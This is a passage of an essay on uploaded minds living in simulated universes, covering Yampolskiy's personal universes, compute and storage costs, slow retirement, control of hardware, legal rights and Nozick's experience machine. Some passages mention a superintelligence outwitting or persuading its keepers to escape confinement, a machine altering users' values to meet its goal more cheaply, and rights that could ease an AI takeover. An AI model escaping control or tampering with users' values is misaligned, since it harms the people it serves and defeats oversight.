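In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes a particularly complete form of isolation, in which a superintelligence would run a separate simulated universe for each person. It would keep adjusting each universe to what that person wants, including danger and hardship if they want those. Yampolskiy divides the job of making AI serve humanity into three parts: learning each person's values, merging them into something everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, and separate universes would make it unnecessary.

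The inhabitants of an artificial universe could be uploads or living people whose bodies robots look after. Uploads are easier to back up and reset, while living people have a stronger claim to be the same people who entered. People could visit each other's universes, or share one if they agreed on its values and kept the option of separating later.

The extra computation would be modest. If the superintelligence used one current AI instance, running on 8 to 16 chips, to play each of an upload's hundred closest neighbours, they would need 800 to 1,600 chips in total, compared with about 20,000 for the upload herself.

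Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is strictly better for everyone except those who want others to have less satisfying universes. But many people's wishes concern real people. A mother may want to live with her actual son, who wants to live somewhere else. The superintelligence can give her an imitation of him, force him to live with her, or refuse her wish. She may also object if her neighbour fills his universe with victims. The other characters in these universes could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing, but no test can confirm this. People would still have to agree on what anyone may create, which brings back some of the merging of values that Yampolskiy hoped to avoid.

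He also suggests making inhabitants forget that their universe is simulated, so they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. This seems like a bad trade, because someone who has forgotten can't ask who maintains the computer or ask to leave.

### Living without wages

An upload's wages wouldn't cover the rent on its chips, so the money would have to come from capital or a guaranteed income. In their 2006 debate, Hanson expected an upload economy to enrich people who owned part of it. Hughes wanted a basic income guarantee because he doubted that his mutual funds would protect him in a world run by elites he couldn't hold to account.

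Hanson answered that it isn't obvious who the poor would be. Uploads with thousands of copies would be the poorest if each copy were counted separately, but among the richest if each family of copies were counted as a unit. Taxing uploads to fund payments to displaced humans could therefore take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

Copying also makes a guaranteed share hard to design. Suppose 10,000 uploads split a fund equally, and one of them makes 10,000 copies of herself. If every copy gets an equal share, she and her copies receive about half the money. The fund would have to pay a fixed amount per original person, or require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it.

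Capital avoids this problem, and it could grow quickly. *The Age of Em* suggests the economy might double every month. If it did, $1 million that kept pace would become about $8 billion in 13 months. The returns alone would then be enough to pay for running an upload at 1x, if chip rents hadn't risen too.

The owner would also need others to respect her claim. In *Uploads Economics 101*, an online discussion of a talk by Hanson, a commenter asks how an investor would collect if a society of uploads refused to pay such enormous returns. Another replies that workers could rob retirees today but don't, because "non-retiree" isn't a category people form coalitions around. Similarly, right-handed people don't band together to rob the left-handed.

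That argument applies better to uploads investing among other uploads than to uploads among superintelligences. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, whereas a superintelligence will never become an ordinary upload. It might still respect uploads' property if the same rules protected property among superintelligences, since robbing one class of owner could make the others worry about being robbed too.

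### Running slowly to save money

An upload could also spend less by running slowly. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. If running an upload at normal speed costs $40,000 an hour and the cost falls in proportion to speed, running it at 1/1,000 of that speed costs $40 an hour.

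However, an upload at that speed takes nearly six weeks to experience one hour, so that hour still costs $40,000. Slowing down spreads her spending over more calendar time but doesn't by itself buy more life. She gains only if her investments grow or chips get cheaper while she waits. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, an hour she postpones for a decade costs a sixteenth as much.

Memory makes this worse, because her synapses take up the same space however slowly she runs. If M is the hourly cost of memory, P the hourly cost of processing at 1x, and s her speed, then:

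cost per calendar hour = M + P × s

cost per hour of experience = M/s + P

Nearly all of the $40,000 is M, because memory determines how many chips she needs. At 1/1,000 speed she would still occupy all 20,000 chips, and an hour of experience would cost about $40 million.

Operators could avoid most of the cost of keeping an upload on the chips by storing her on ordinary disks and loading her onto the chips for one hour in every 1,000. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes about 2 petabytes of data in its central case. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $55 an hour.

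| Average speed | Processing per calendar hour | With storage | Cost per hour of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | $4,000 | $4,055 | $40,550 |
| 1/1,000 | $40 | $95 | $95,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 4 cents | $55 | $55 million |

These figures leave out loading. If it took a minute, each session would cost another $670 or so.

At about 1/730 of human speed, storing an upload costs as much as the processing it needs, and running it more slowly saves little. Hanson calls this speed the "base speed" in *The Ghosts Of Em*. If storage cost a hundredth as much, the base speed would fall to 1/73,000. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports a far lower estimate, which Hanson made from Grace's figures for the brain's memory and computing needs. His middle value was one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an upload running since the universe began would have experienced little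 more than a year. His range covers a factor of 100 million, so the base speed is very uncertain.

A slow life is also risky. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar year that a war, a bankruptcy or a change of government destroys the upload's computer. She would survive for 100 calendar years on average, which she would experience as a century at 1x speed but as about five weeks at 1/1,000. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, partly because they are subjectively closer to death from this kind of instability, and partly because they have little influence and can safely be ignored. In *Fast Em Bosses*, he expects faster uploads to be richer, win more arguments and have higher status. The slowest uploads would therefore have the least influence over outside decisions, even though they have the most reason to worry about them.

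### Who controls the machine

Whoever runs the hardware can pause, copy, edit or delete the inhabitants, and an edit could remove an upload's wish to complain about earlier edits. Karnofsky describes the operator's control as almost unlimited. He warns that if the law let server owners run whatever they liked, people could force digital copies to work, experiment on them, or publish them so that anyone with a server could abuse them.

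Uploads can't defend the computer they run on from inside their virtual world. An upload can lock the door of her virtual house, but the lock is data on the same computer and won't stop anyone from cutting the power. To guard the building that houses the computer, she would need cameras, robots and allies in the physical world that could match anything a superintelligence might send, so she would again be competing with superintelligences.

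Someone else would therefore have to guard the computers. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagines a singleton that rules the physical world and keeps the computers safe while everyone else lives in virtual worlds. Yampolskiy thinks the physical world should be easier to secure once most people have left it, but leaves how to secure it for later work. Although fewer people would be around to attack them, fewer would also notice if the singleton stopped protecting the computers.

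Even a careful host could wrong uploads by confining them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a whole brain emulation whose developer confines her to a research centre and a set of virtual environments. Security measures stop her when she tries to leave, and they stay in place around the clock even once she seldom tries. The paper compares her to an innocent prisoner, who is wronged by confinement even on days when he doesn't try to escape. By that standard, a comfortable artificial world can still be a prison if nobody is allowed to leave. An upload can leave only if another host will run her, so a right to leave would do little for an upload who can't pay one.

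Chalmers considers the reverse situation, in which humans keep AIs inside a simulation. He thinks confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, because it would outwit or persuade its keepers. Ordinary uploads would have no such advantage over a superintelligent keeper. He also says that switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, but that nothing stops the keepers from slowing it down. If superintelligences slowed the uploads' simulation instead of switching it off, the uploads would feel no different, but they would experience less before something destroyed their computer.

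### What could protect the inhabitants

The best protection for uploads would be a superintelligence that cared about them. How much it would have to care depends on how far it had expanded. On today's chips, each upload running at 1x draws 14 megawatts, so eight billion of them would draw about 1.1 × 10^17 watts. That is nearly two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but only about one part in three billion of the Sun's total output. Hosting everyone would therefore take a large share of the energy available to a superintelligence confined to the Earth, but a tiny share for one that had spread through the solar system.

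Slight concern for humans might therefore be enough in the long run, if people survived that long. But Chalmers warns that we can't expect humans to survive if a superintelligence is neutral about human existence. Even if it valued all conscious life, he thinks our chances would be unclear at best. It could, for instance, use the same chips to run a larger number of simpler, happier minds.

Another of his worries applies especially to personal universes. A machine required to fulfill people's values might change them instead, since making someone love a bare room may be easier than building her a city. Yampolskiy simply assumes the AI won't tamper with its users to improve its score. He suggests having people judge their lives from outside by watching a recording, but a user whose values the machine had changed would approve of the recording too.

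Law could at least restrain human owners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that digital people will by default have no legal protection. It says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue, and for banning simulations of living people without their consent. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Uploads who have retired to slow, private lives pose little such danger, but a law protecting them would need to keep ambitious AIs from claiming the same status.

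*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) predicts that continuity of existence will become a fundamental right of AI persons, as the right to life is for humans, and proposes balancing it against other rights. How well this right would protect uploads depends on what can outweigh it, and it would protect them little if the cost of the chips were enough to justify deleting them.

Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* has more concrete rules. New digital people would start with a prepaid contract that lets them exist until at least 100 years after the birth of their biological original. Whoever hosts them would have to tell them what they are, get their consent before making significant changes to their environment, and stop running them if they asked.

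For someone who uploads at 30, a 70-year contract would cost about $25 billion at today's prices if she ran at human speed throughout, or $34 million if she spent all of it in storage. The contract should therefore specify how much experience she gets, because a host that promised only to keep her running for 70 years could run her at a millionth of human speed, and she would experience only 37 minutes.

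Laws and contracts also need someone strong enough to enforce them. Hanson has argued that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that much more powerful AIs with different values would have little reason to obey our laws, and that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. An upload gains little by owning the computer she runs on, because ownership is itself a legal claim. She could keep backups on computers with different owners, so that no single owner could delete her. But each backup is a complete copy of her, so the more owners she relies on, the more of them could run her without permission.

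Karnofsky also describes protections that don't rely on a court. The designers of an artificial world could make violence impossible by never sending the signals of one inhabitant's punch to another. They could make the world undo any change that put a dictator in power or took away a basic right. Such a rule would be much harder to break than a constitution, because the world itself would enforce it.

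The same power could make a tyranny permanent. In Karnofsky's example, a community of digital people forms a government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. Its leader then reprograms the world so that nobody can remove him. If someone is about to do so, the program blocks the action or returns the world to an earlier state, perhaps resetting everyone's memories too. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the computer, but anyone who cared might be light-years away.

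Competition might normally break a regime that can't change, because its society should fall behind its rivals. Uploads who have given up competing would lose that safeguard. If a singleton guards their computers, an unchanging tyranny can last as long as an unchanging democracy. Rules built into the uploads' world could protect them from one another very well, but not from whoever controls the hardware, because that party can rewrite the rules.

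### Whether it would be a good life

Suppose the protections hold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons to refuse. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. The machine would also limit us to a reality that people had made.

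In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of philosophers said they would refuse to enter an experience machine and 13% said they would enter. Part of the reluctance may be attachment to the life people already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could return to their real lives. He didn't describe those lives, and nearly half of the students chose to stay in the machine.

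In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers answers that life in a virtual world can be as valuable as life outside it. He argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data, and that what happens to them really happens. Nozick's machine also differs from ordinary virtual reality in that its users don't know they are in it, its events are scripted in advance, and each user is alone. People in a shared virtual world can know where they are, make their own choices, and form friendships with others who are really there. Virtual worlds are made by people, but Chalmers points out that so are the cities where many of us already live.

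This is a convincing defence of some artificial worlds. If two uploads build a house together, they have cooperated, argued and made something they can both use, even if the bricks are data. The defence is weaker for someone alone in a personal universe. Her virtual table may be a real digital object, but if her virtual husband has no experiences, he doesn't love her, even if he acts as though he does. If she has also forgotten that he is simulated, she is wrong about one of the most important things in her life. Her world would have much of what people dislike about Nozick's machine, although she would still make her own choices in it.

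In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where technology can meet every practical need. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, because people could turn to hobbies, exercise and raising children. The larger problem is that machines could make many of those efforts unnecessary too. People would have little practical reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if a program predicted their taste more accurately than they did. Uploads would reach this stage early, since their bodies need no exercise and their operators could write skills directly into their brains if they knew how.

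According to Bostrom, such a life could still hold great pleasure, absorbing experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. The effort is necessary within the game because a ball that a machine places in the hole doesn't count.

Some purposes might not need to be invented. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a superintelligence can't supply it, however much better its songs are. Nor can it keep your promises for you, or take your place in a tradition that matters because particular people carry it on. These purposes depend on other people who have wishes of their own. In a universe built around you, the superintelligence could create characters who asked for your songs, but they would ask because you wanted them to, whereas a friend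 in a shared world might prefer somebody else's.
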